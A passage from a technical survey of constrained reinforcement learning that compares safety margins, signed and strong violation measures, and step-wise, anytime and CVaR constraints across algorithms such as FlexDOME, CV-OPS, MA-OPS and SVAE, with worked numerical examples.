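If the length of the run is known, a fixed margin is enough. In *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach*, Bai, Bedi and colleagues (2021) tighten the constraint by a constant κ. The tightened problem is still a linear programme, so strong duality holds, and they solve it with a primal-dual method that needs no model of the environment. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm* (2022) applies the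 same tightening to a policy-gradient method.

### A margin has to cover its own episode's error

In the following four episodes, the error is the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the tightened threshold.

| Episode | Error | Margin | Cost minus threshold | Positive part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | +0.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
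| Total | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |

The total margin equals the total error, so the signed violation is zero. The strong violation is 0.2 because the unused margins in episodes 2 and 4 cannot offset the violation in episode 1.

The same happens with the dual method on the two-action problem. In the earlier run of 10,000 episodes with a step size of 0.01, the signed violation was 100 and the strong violation was 2,550. Lowering the threshold by 0.01 gives margins that add up to 100. The learner then plays fast for the first 197 episodes and slightly less than half the time after that. It plays fast in exactly 5,000 episodes overall, so the signed violation is zero. But each of those episodes still exceeds the original threshold by 0.5, so the strong violation is 2,500, which is only 2% lower than without the margin.

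A margin of 0.5 would be wide enough for these swings. The learner would then play fast for 100 episodes and slow from then on. Its strong violation would be 50, and it would earn no reward after episode 100.

If episode k has error e_k and safety margin ε_k, the strong violation is the sum of [e_k − ε_k]+ over all episodes. It stops growing if, from some episode onwards, the margin is at least as large as the error. Oscillations of constant size would need a constant margin, which reduces total reward in proportion to the number of episodes K. The learner therefore has to damp the oscillations before a shrinking margin can help.

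### FlexDOME: regularisation with a shrinking margin

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, combines a margin with the regularised primal-dual method described earlier. With one constraint, its multiplier update is

λ_{k+1} = (1 − η_k t_k) λ_k + η_k (C̃_k(π_k) + ε_k − α), kept between 0 and 4H/g,

where g is the Slater gap, t_k the weight of the regularisation and η_k the step size. The policy update is the usual multiplicative one. All three parameters shrink during the run:

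t_k = k^(−1/6), η_k = k^(−5/6), and ε_k of order k^(−1/6) with a slowly growing logarithmic factor.

FlexDOME also covers tasks in which the threshold is unknown and the learner sees only noisy samples of it. In these tasks, FlexDOME uses the average of the samples.

In the two-action example, the regularised solution exceeds the threshold by tλ without a margin and by tλ − ε with a margin of ε. If ε equals t, the solution is exactly that of the original problem, x = 0.5 and λ = 1. A wider margin moves the solution to the safe side of the threshold and leaves room for other errors.

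The analysis rests on a pair of bounds for a single episode. They hold once the margin has fallen to g/2 or less. With Φ_k for the potential, which measures the distance to the regularised solution,

[R(π*) − R(π_k)]+ ≤ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + t_k H ln A + (H/g) ε_k,

[C(π_k) − α]+ ≤ [ H^(3/2) √(2Φ_k) + (4H/g) t_k − ε_k ]+.

The safety margin adds to the bound on the reward shortfall and subtracts from the bound on the violation. Expanding the potential leaves four errors that the margin must offset.

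| Source of error | Size in episode k | Margin it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | k^(−1/2) | Any multiple of k^(−1/6), eventually |
| Overshoot | k^(−1/3) | Any multiple of k^(−1/6), eventually |
| Estimation | k^(−1/6), with logarithms | The same rate with a larger constant |
| Regularisation bias | (4H/g) k^(−1/6) | The same amount |

Zuo and colleagues split the margin into four parts, one for each error. From some episode onwards, each part is at least as large as its error, so the violation in those episodes is zero. The strong violation is therefore constant up to logarithmic factors.

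The exponents follow from two requirements. Suppose t_k and ε_k both shrink as k^(−a). For the influence of the starting point to fade, the sum of the products η_k t_k must grow without limit, so the step size η_k can shrink no faster than k^(a−1). Estimation errors add up to about √k by episode k and contribute a term √(η_k √k) to the violation, which is k^(a/2 − 1/4) when the step size shrinks at that fastest rate. The margin covers this term only if a is at most 1/6. A larger a loses less reward, so the best choice is a = 1/6, which gives a step size of k^(−5/6).

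The strong regret is a sum of terms of order k^(−1/6), so it is of order K^(5/6). If each term is exactly k^(−1/6), the sum is about 120,000 after a million episodes, compared with 1,000 for √K. Zuo and colleagues note that changing the decay rates alone cannot reduce the regret to order √K.

Their proof seems to omit the error from the regularised solution moving between episodes as t_k and ε_k shrink. It bounds how far the new policy and multiplier are from the solution for episode k, then treats this as their distance from the solution for episode k + 1. In the two-action example, the solution moves by about k^(−7/6) per episode, up to logarithmic factors, and the learner lags behind it by about k^(−1/6). A margin with a larger constant would cover this lag. In other problems, the solution may be more sensitive to small changes in t_k, so the theorem needs an additional argument.

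Zuo and colleagues also give a last-iterate guarantee, with the margin and the regularisation weight fixed at order e. After about 1/e⁴ updates, the policy's reward is within order e of the best safe reward, and the policy does not violate the constraint. Earlier guarantees for regularised methods only ensured that the final violation was small. However, the proof assumes that the learner already knows the environment.

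### How large the constant is

The episode bounds apply only once the margin is at most g/2. Before that, the proof charges the full H for every episode. The length of this initial phase does not depend on K, which is why the total counts as constant. It does depend on the problem. The full expression for the margin is

ε_k = 3.6 √(H³M) k^(−1/6) (ln(4SAHk/δ))^(1/4),

where M is of order mH³S√A/g. Solving ε_k = g/2 for k gives an initial phase of order

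m³ H^18 S³ A^(3/2) / g⁹,

apart from logarithms. Halving the gap makes it about 500 times longer.

For the problem in the paper's experiment, with 20 states, five actions, five-step episodes and one constraint, the gap can be at most 2.5. Even then, the initial phase lasts about 2 × 10^27 episodes, or more than 10^16 years at 1,000 episodes per second. In any shorter run, the theorem does not rule out the learner violating the constraint as badly as possible in every episode. The theorem shows that the violation can stop growing, but it gives no useful limit on its size.

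### What the experiment adds

The oscillating primal-dual baseline described earlier comes from Zuo and colleagues' test of FlexDOME, which also included UOpt-RPGPD, the regularised method with uniform-PAC guarantees. They ran each method for 80,000 episodes. The threshold was fixed in one setting, and in the other the learner saw samples of it whose standard deviation was half their mean.

With the noisy threshold, only FlexDOME kept its violation near zero. Its strong violation levelled off, while the totals for the other two methods kept growing. With the fixed threshold, FlexDOME was again the safest but had somewhat higher reward regret than UOpt-RPGPD. It also did almost as well as a version that knew the true threshold.

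In these runs, Zuo and colleagues multiplied the theorem's margin by 10^(−5) and the exploration bonus by 10^(−3). With a gap of 2.5, the unscaled margin would start at about 26,000 and be about 4,900 in the last episode. No policy could satisfy it, because none can stay more than 2.5 below the threshold. The scaled margin falls from about 0.26 to 0.05, which a learner can satisfy.

The scaled margin may be too small to explain the flat curve by itself. In the test problems, an action's cost, in the sense used here, equals its reward. The optimal multiplier is therefore 1, as in the two-action example, and the regularised solution exceeds the threshold by about t_k − ε_k. With the theorem's regularisation weight, t_k is about 0.15 at the end of the run, so the excess would be about 0.1 per episode, or roughly 10,000 over the whole run. The experiment probably used a weaker regularisation,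 or a margin computed from a much smaller gap.

Zuo and colleagues also varied the scaling factor. Larger margins reduced the strong violation further but increased the reward regret. A user would have to find a good factor by trial and error, and trials with too small a margin would be unsafe. The experiment is good evidence that a small, shrinking margin helps a regularised learner, but it doesn't show that the theorem's settings are practical.

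### Learning a safe policy first

A different design reaches constant strong violation with a better regret rate. In their 2024 paper on hard constraints, Stradi and colleagues study tasks in which an opponent may change the rewards in every episode, while the costs are drawn from a fixed distribution. Their algorithm, CV-OPS, is not given a safe policy, so it first searches for one with a large slack and may violate the constraint during the search. It then uses that policy as a baseline to keep all later episodes safe.

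*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (Zuo and Stradi, 2026) reports that CV-OPS finds a baseline whose slack is at least half the Slater gap g. For g up to 1, CV-OPS has strong violation of order 1/g⁴ and regret of order √K/g² + 1/g⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors and problem size.

The regret in this result is signed, and Zuo, Wang and He contrast it with their own strong bound. For fixed rewards, the difference matters little, because the earlier inequality between signed and strong regret also gives CV-OPS a strong regret of order √K, with a larger constant. FlexDOME's advantages are that its updates take less computation, since CV-OPS has to solve an optimisation problem over occupancy measures in every episode, and that its regularisation makes the policy itself converge.

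### No violation in any episode

If the learner has to be safe from the first episode, it needs a known safe policy with some slack. One reason is the impossibility argument in the first section. Another is that a cautious learner plans with the highest plausible costs, which at the start are so high that its planning problem may have no solution. The learner can play the known policy to collect data until a solution exists.

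OptPess-LP, the zero-violation algorithm of Liu and colleagues, stops repeating the known policy once that policy's highest plausible cost falls below the midpoint between its true cost and the threshold. Policies close to the known one then pass the cautious test too, but the best safe policy may still fail. To compensate, the learner adds an extra-large bonus to its reward estimates, so it favours actions it has rarely tried.

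OptPess-LP solves a linear programme in every episode. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs with Linear Function Approximation* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to tasks with too many states to list. Its learner plays the known policy only while its estimate of that policy's cost is too uncertain. In a one-step version of the problem, the number of such episodes grows as ln K. In all other episodes it plays a softmax policy whose weight balances reward against caution. It finds this weight by bisection, halving the range of candidates at each step. The computing time is polynomial and does not depend on the number of states. The regret still grows as √K, but with higher powers of the episode length and the number of features than in methods that allow violations.

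Stradi and colleagues' algorithm for a known safe policy, S-OPS, begins exploring immediately. It picks a promising candidate policy and computes an upper limit w on its expected cost. If w is above the threshold, the learner plays the known policy, whose cost is at most β, with probability

(w − α) / (w − β),

and the candidate otherwise. The expected cost of this random choice is at most α. For example, let the threshold be 0.5 and the candidate's limit 1. If the known policy costs 0.4, the learner can try the candidate in one episode out of six. If it costs 0.49, the learner can try it in about one out of 50.

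The learner draws again before each episode, so the random choice counts as a single policy and the strong violation is zero. But when it draws the candidate, it spends the whole episode following a policy that may be unsafe. OptPess-LP avoids this because, with high probability, every policy it selects is safe on its own.

A known policy with little slack makes exploration slow, even if much safer policies exist. The known policy's slack, d, may be far smaller than g. In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi proved that S-OPS has regret of order √K/d, which improves on the original √K/d² for small d. Their new algorithm, MA-OPS, first uses the mixing rule to search for a better baseline. It stops searching when a pessimistic estimate of the slack it has found is at least half of an optimistic estimate of g, and then runs S-OPS with the new baseline.

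The table gives only the dependence on K and the slack, for slacks up to 1. For OptPess-PrimalDual, g is the slack of the policy whose cost the learner knows.

| Method | Strong violation | Regret | Prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-PrimalDual | No bound; signed violation is constant | √K/g + 1/g² | The cost of a strictly safe policy |
| FlexDOME | Constant up to logarithms | K^(5/6) | A lower bound on the Slater gap |
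| CV-OPS | 1/g⁴ | √K/g² + 1/g⁴ | No safe policy |
| OptPess-LP | Zero | √K/d + 1/d² | A safe policy and its cost |
| Kitamura and colleagues | Zero | √K/d + 1/d² | A safe policy, its slack and linear features |
| MA-OPS | Zero | √K/g + 1/(dg) | A safe policy and an upper limit on its cost |

Suppose the constant factors in the bounds are 1, K is a million episodes, d = 0.001 and g = 0.1. Then a bound of √K/d is a million, which is useless if episodes have one step. The bound for MA-OPS is 20,000.

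Zuo and Stradi prove that no algorithm that is safe in every episode can improve on the MA-OPS rate by more than logarithmic factors. The 1/(dg) term comes from a choice between two promising actions, one of which has slack g. The learner has to identify which one. Until it does, it can play only policies that are safe whichever action has the slack, and these can use the two actions in only about a fraction d/g of the episodes. Telling the actions apart takes about 1/g² observations, and therefore about 1/(dg) episodes, during which the learner loses reward by relying on its cautious baseline.

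## Which measure fits which safety requirement

Safety in every episode requires a known safe policy and costs reward while the learner explores. Whether a weaker guarantee would do depends on how excess cost turns into harm. Consider four invented histories of 1,000 episodes, in which the excess over the threshold is

- (a) +0.5 and −0.5 in turn,
- (b) +0.01 in every episode,
- (c) +10 in one episode halfway through and 0 in all others,
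- (d) +1 in each of the first ten episodes and 0 afterwards.

| Measure | (a) | (b) | (c) | (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed sum | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Strong sum | 250 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Sum of squared positive parts | 125 | 0.1 | 100 | 10 |
| Episodes above 0.1 | 500 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| Maximum | 0.5 | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Last value | −0.5 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

History (a) is the safest by the signed sum and the last value, but by far the worst by the strong sum. The other three all have a strong violation of 10, but their dangers differ. Only (c) would destroy a boiler that bursts at 5 above the threshold. A regulator that fines every excess above 0.1 would issue ten fines for (d), one for (c) and none for (b). If the last policy stays in use after episode 1,000, only (b) keeps exceeding the threshold.

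The squared sum gives more weight to large excesses. Write V for the strong sum, Q for the squared sum, M for the largest excess and N for the number of episodes above the threshold. Then

V²/N ≤ Q ≤ M × V.

The first inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because no excess is larger than M. Both are equalities in all four histories because the positive excesses within each history are the same size. Since M is at most H, a strong sum of order √K implies a squared sum of order at most H√K. The converse fails, as in the earlier example of an excess of 0.1 in every round.

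The squared sum is better than the strong sum for limiting severe excesses. If the squared sum is Q, at most Q/e² episodes can exceed the threshold by e or more, and none can exceed it by more than √Q. A squared sum of 100 therefore allows at most four episodes that exceed the threshold by 5, whereas a strong sum of 100 allows 20.

### When violations should cancel

The signed sum is the right measure for a shared budget. If an advertising program pays for all its episodes from one account, its expected total spending is Kα plus the signed violation. Under strong violation, history (a) would score 250 for moving money from one day to another.

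The account pays actual costs while the signed sum uses expected costs, but the two totals stay close over many episodes. Suppose each episode costs 0 or 1 with equal probability. Over 1,000 episodes, the expected total is 500 and the standard deviation of the actual total is about 16, so a reserve of 32, about 6% of the expected total, is usually enough. If the account cannot be overdrawn at any point, Aggarwal's budget violation fits better than the final total because it depends on the order of the episodes.

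Limiting the total violation during training does not make the final policy safe. In *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan and Zhu (2023) point this out about earlier models that set such a limit. In those models, the environment may stop the process early, but the learner keeps the reward it has earned so far, which gives it a reason to choose unsafe actions.

The signed sum can also suit a requirement where the cost is a harm and not a resource. Suppose the cost is the expected number of crashes per episode, the threshold is 0.01, and a learner alternates between 0.02 and 0. Over 1,000 episodes it would cause ten crashes on average, as many as a learner that stays at the threshold. Müller and colleagues object to this kind of cancellation because careful driving does not make up for hitting a wall. The careful episodes do not undo any crash, but they prevent some that the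 threshold would have allowed. If only the total number of crashes matters, the signed sum measures it correctly, since it is 0 for both learners. The strong sum is 5 for the alternating learner and 0 for the other, even though both cause the same expected number of crashes.

So the permanence of the harm is not enough reason to use strong violation. There must also be a reason why staying below the limit in a careful episode should not offset exceeding it in another.

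### Harm that later caution cannot offset

A strong measure can fit a safety requirement when harm begins only at the threshold. For example, if a cable does not wear under any load up to its rating, reducing a load that is already within the rating has no benefit. If wear above the rating is proportional to the excess load, the strong sum measures the total wear.

Another reason to use a strong measure is that the limit may apply to each episode separately. Suppose each episode is the treatment of a different patient, and the limit is a 1% risk of a serious complication. A learner that exposes half the patients to a 2% risk and the other half to no risk averages 1%, but it exceeds the limit for the first half. A speed limit similarly applies to every trip.

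Zuo and colleagues motivate FlexDOME's strong bounds with two cases. In a power grid, repeated violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, and in automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches may cause irreversible harm. Strong violation suits the grid if stress is proportional to the excess. It suits anaesthesia less well, because it counts one breach of 10 the same as 1,000 breaches of 0.01, and the large breach may kill a patient who would tolerate the small ones. The sum of squared excesses or the maximum excess fits anaesthesia better.

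### Training in a simulator

If all the learning takes place in a simulator, even a large strong violation during training is harmless, and only the deployed policy matters. A last-iterate guarantee fits this requirement directly. The small permanent excess in (b) is then the most serious of the four, because it continues after deployment and adds up to 1,000 over 100,000 real episodes.

However, the last value of a single run is weak evidence. History (a) ends at −0.5 only because it has an even number of episodes, and stopping one episode earlier would have left a policy at +0.5. Meeting the requirement takes either a proof that covers the final policy or a separate test of it.

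The simulator also has to match reality. If it does not, engineers usually let the learner keep adapting after deployment, when its violations occur in the real system. The learner then needs both a good starting policy from the simulator and a strong bound for the episodes that follow.

### Catastrophic and irreversible harm

A sublinear total is not enough when a single failure is catastrophic. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in episode k is 0.01/√k. The total risk over K episodes then grows in line with √K and reaches about 20 after a million episodes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 50% over the first 1,250 episodes and about 2 in a billion over all million. Even a constant total is not enough, because a total risk of 1 spread over many episodes leaves a 37% chance of survival.

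In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) replace the sum of payoffs with a product. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the learner maximises the chance of avoiding it altogether. The learner may ask a mentor what to do. They prove that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the standard online setting, their algorithm's regret and rate of asking both tend to zero as the run gets longer.

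*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same idea. Its learner acts on its own when the current state is close to one it has already asked about, and asks for help otherwise. The paper also considers an additive measure, the total irreversible damage, and requires it to be subconstant, meaning it must tend to zero as the length of the run grows. Damage cannot shrink during a run, so the requirement applies across runs of different lengths. A learner that prepares for a longer run has to set its parameters more cautiously from the start.

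In a CMDP, the closest requirement is zero violation in every episode, which a learner can meet if it knows a strictly safe policy. Even then, the threshold may allow too much risk. If the cost is the probability of a catastrophe and the threshold is 0.001, the guarantee of Zuo and Stradi permits that risk in every episode. Over 1,000 episodes at the threshold, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 63%. Longer runs therefore need a stricter threshold to keep the overall risk the same.

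A cap on the largest excess is enough if the breaking point lies some way above the threshold, as it does for the boiler. Yuan and Lamperski prove such a cap for each round, but their learner knows the constraint. A CMDP learner that knows nothing about its costs may exceed any useful cap in its first episode.

### What an expected total still hides

Each term of the strong sum is an expected total, so costs can still cancel between the steps of an episode and between safe and unsafe runs of the same policy. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (2026) gives an example with a budget of 25 per episode. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 of 100 episodes and 100 in the other ten has an average cost of 10, so it meets the budget even though one episode in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

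In a task with 100 steps per episode, that policy and two others all have an expected total of 10 and a strong violation of zero.

| Policy | Cost of a run | Average of the worst 10% of runs | Largest cost of a step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | 0 in 90% of runs; 1 at every step in the rest | 100 | 1 |
| Bursts | 1 at ten steps of every run | 10 | 1 |
| Even | 0.1 at every step | 10 | 0.1 |

A limit of 25 on the actual cost of every run would rule out only the gambling policy, while a limit of 0.25 on each step would also rule out the burst policy.

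*Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures cancellation within one policy in language model training and calls it safety compensation. A cost model scores each response to a prompt, and a score of zero or less counts as safe. The usual constraint limits the average score, so if two responses score −10 and 5, the language model passes with an average of −2.5 even though the second response is unsafe.

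The scale makes this compensation especially misleading. The formula used to fit the scores to human labels converts a score of C to a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−C)) that the response is unsafe. Lowering one score from −5 to −10 reduces that probability from 0.7% to 0.005%, which hardly matters. But in the average, it offsets an increase in another response's score from 0 to 5, which raises that response's probability of being unsafe from 50% to 99.3%.

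Peng and colleagues started from a model whose average cost was already below the threshold, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the average constraint did not improve safety. When they penalised only the positive part of each cost score, the number of unsafe responses fell. Their method, RePO, trains on reward alone when a response is safe, and on reward minus a multiple of the cost when it is unsafe. This resembles the two-value multiplier in CPD-PO, but RePO switches based on the individual response rather than the policy's expected cost.

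### Limits on single steps

Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, argue that a robot has to avoid obstacles at every step, whatever its average over the episode. With a threshold τ for each step, they measure

step-wise violation = Σ [c_h(s,a) − τ]+,

where the sum runs over all steps of all episodes and s and a are the state and action that actually occur. Their own costs depend only on the state. A careful step no longer offsets a dangerous one, and neither does a run that happens to go well.

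A step limit is also more pessimistic, as Pandit and colleagues warn. With τ = 0.5 in the two-action example, the only safe policy is to always play slow, which earns nothing. In *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) give the practical example of a drone that may use a lot of energy for a short time, as long as it does not drain its battery.

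In exchange, clipping no longer rules out backward induction, because the positive part of one action's excess is simply another cost for that action. LSVI-AE, an algorithm by Wei, Liu and Ying (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints*, uses this. In every state it picks the action with the highest value of

estimated future reward − Z × [estimated excess]+.

The penalty weight Z grows with every observed violation and is at least k in episode k. Because the estimates are optimistic, the learner tries many actions early on that may be unsafe. Wei and colleagues intend this, because early trials show which actions are unsafe and so prevent violations in later episodes. With d features, the step-wise violation is of order H√(dK), and they prove that no algorithm can guarantee a violation of lower order than √(HK).

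Some methods assume that every state offers a safe action. A car that enters a bend too fast has no safe action, so it has to slow down while the road is still straight. Xiong and colleagues handle this by working backwards from the last step. They call a state potentially unsafe if it is unsafe itself or if every action in it might lead to a potentially unsafe state. The learner first treats every state as safe, then adds to the set of potentially unsafe states as it gathers data.

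*Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, October 2026) extended this approach to costs that depend on the action and the step. Its algorithm, SVAE, requires that a safe policy exist from the starting state, but the policy need not be known. SVAE keeps an action as a candidate as long as its lowest plausible cost is within the limit and it has never led to a state without candidates. It then plans optimistically using only the candidate actions.

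With high probability, the step-wise violation of SVAE is of order

H√(SAK) + S²AH².

The first term comes from actions with excess cost x. The learner needs about 1/x² trials to identify such an action, and each trial adds x, for a total of about 1/x. If x is very small, the learner may never identify the action, but then n trials add only nx. The smaller of 1/x and nx is at most √n, and summing over all states, actions and steps gives H√(SAK). The second term comes from the S²AH possible transitions, because the first occurrence of each may lead the learner into a dead end for up to H steps.

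If every action that breaks the limit does so by at least Δ, each contributes at most about 1/Δ, and the bound becomes

SAH/Δ + S²AH²,

which grows only logarithmically with K. With S, A and H equal to 5, Δ = 0.1 and a million episodes, the two bounds are about 28,000 and 4,400, ignoring constants and logarithms. A finite table of actions always has such a gap, though it may be tiny. Policies under an expected-total constraint have none, because a slight change in the mixing probabilities can exceed the threshold by as little as one likes. That is why the linear-programming learner in the earlier example still exceeded its threshold after a million episodes.

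The regret bound of SVAE adapts to the difficulty of the particular task:

√(SAHK Var) + S√(AH³ min(K, D)) + S²AH².

Var is the largest variance of the total reward under any safe policy. (The bound also holds with K Var replaced by the variance that the learner encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode.) A step limit can reduce Var by removing random branches from the task. If rewards are deterministic and a safe path has at most n random branches, each with outcomes that differ in value by at most d, then Var is at most nd²/4. For example, three branches with differences of up to 2 give a variance of at most 3, while the general limit of H²/4 is 100 for 20-step episodes. If Var is zero, the regret grows only logarithmically.

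D measures how hard it is to identify the unsafe actions. An action with an excess of 0.1 contributes 1/0.1² = 100. Suppose an action has a low immediate cost but leads, with probability 0.01, to a state whose only two actions both have an excess of 0.1. It contributes (100 + 100)/0.01 = 20,000, since the learner must reach that state often enough to rule out both actions. Zuo and colleagues prove a lower bound that also depends on Var and D, so neither difficulty is an artefact of the algorithm. The upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H√S in the term with D.

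Step-wise constraints still average over the randomness in each action's cost. Because c_h(s,a) is a mean, an action whose cost is 0 or 1 with equal probability satisfies a limit of 0.5, even though its cost is twice the limit half the time.

### Limits on what a run actually costs

The drone needs a limit on the energy it actually uses, because a flight can drain the battery even when the expected total is within its capacity. McMahan and Zhu's anytime constraint requires the actual cost so far to stay within the budget at every step, with probability one.

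A policy then has to keep track of its accumulated cost. Suppose an episode has two steps and a budget of 1. Gambling gives a reward of 1 and a cost of 0 or 1 with equal probability, while waiting has no reward or cost. Gambling twice has an expected cost of 1, which satisfies the expected constraint, but one run in four has a cost of 2. To stay within the budget in every run, a policy without memory can gamble only once, for a reward of 1. A policy that gambles again only if the first gamble had no cost also stays within the budget, and its expected reward is 1.5.

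McMahan and Zhu prove that finding the best such policy is NP-hard, even with one state, two actions and known costs. The knapsack problem is a special case in which the learner decides at each step whether to pack an item with a given value and weight. With two constraints, even finding a policy that satisfies both is NP-hard. The best achievable reward can also jump when a cost changes slightly, so linear programming does not work.

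The problem becomes manageable if costs take only a few values. The learner adds the cost so far to the state and solves an ordinary Markov decision process that leaves out any action that might exceed the budget. If step costs are multiples of 0.1 up to 1 and an episode has 20 steps, there are at most 201 possible totals, so the number of states grows by a factor of at most 201. For finer costs, McMahan and Zhu round the totals and accept a small overrun. *Saute RL* (2022) also augments the state, but treats this as a change to the environment, which leaves the choice of learning algorithm open. One of its examples is landing an aircraft, where a success probability of 0.99 may not be enough.

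Where certainty is too much to ask, one can limit the tail of the cost distribution instead. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level β is the average cost of the worst fraction β of outcomes:

CVaR = the minimum over t of t + E[(cost − t)+]/β.

For the gambling policy, the CVaR of the total cost is 100 at β = 0.1 and 50 at β = 0.2. A CVaR limit of 25 at either level would exclude it, and the other two policies would pass with a CVaR of 10.

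If costs cannot be negative, a limit on their mean gives a weak limit on the tail. By Markov's inequality, a mean of at most 25 limits the chance of a cost of 100 or more to 25%. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) therefore slightly overstates the case for such costs when it holds that the mean reveals nothing about the tail in general, but it shows how a different penalty gives a better limit. If the penalty is 1 whenever the cost exceeds a limit and 0 otherwise, its mean is the probability of a violation. If the penalty is the positive part of the excess over a limit α, a mean of δ ensures that the CVaR is at most α + δ/β, which follows from setting t = α in the CVaR formula. The gambling policy has δ = 7.5 for α = 25, so with β = 0.1 the bound is 25 + 75 = 100, which equals the policy's actual CVaR.

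A stricter alternative is to compare whole cost distributions. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (2026) considers expected-cost constraints inadequate for language models where tail risk is crucial. It aims for stochastic dominance over a reference model, which means the trained model should be no more likely than the reference to exceed any given cost. This criterion may not rank two policies. For example, the gambling policy is less likely than the even one to cost more than 5 but more likely to cost more than 50, so neither dominates.

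*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues, 2025) makes CVaR constraints compatible with ordinary learning algorithms by applying CVaR to the costs of individual steps, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and action. For a fixed t, each step has the cost t + (c − t)+/β, and the task is an ordinary CMDP that a standard primal-dual method can solve. The learner also has to search for the best t. Strong duality holds if, for every t in some range around the best one, some policy satisfies the constraints strictly.

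However, any measure of the distribution of step costs treats the gambling and burst policies alike, because under both, 10% of all steps have a cost of 1 and the rest have a cost of 0. To limit the tail of an episode's total cost, a learner again has to keep track of the cost it has already accumulated.
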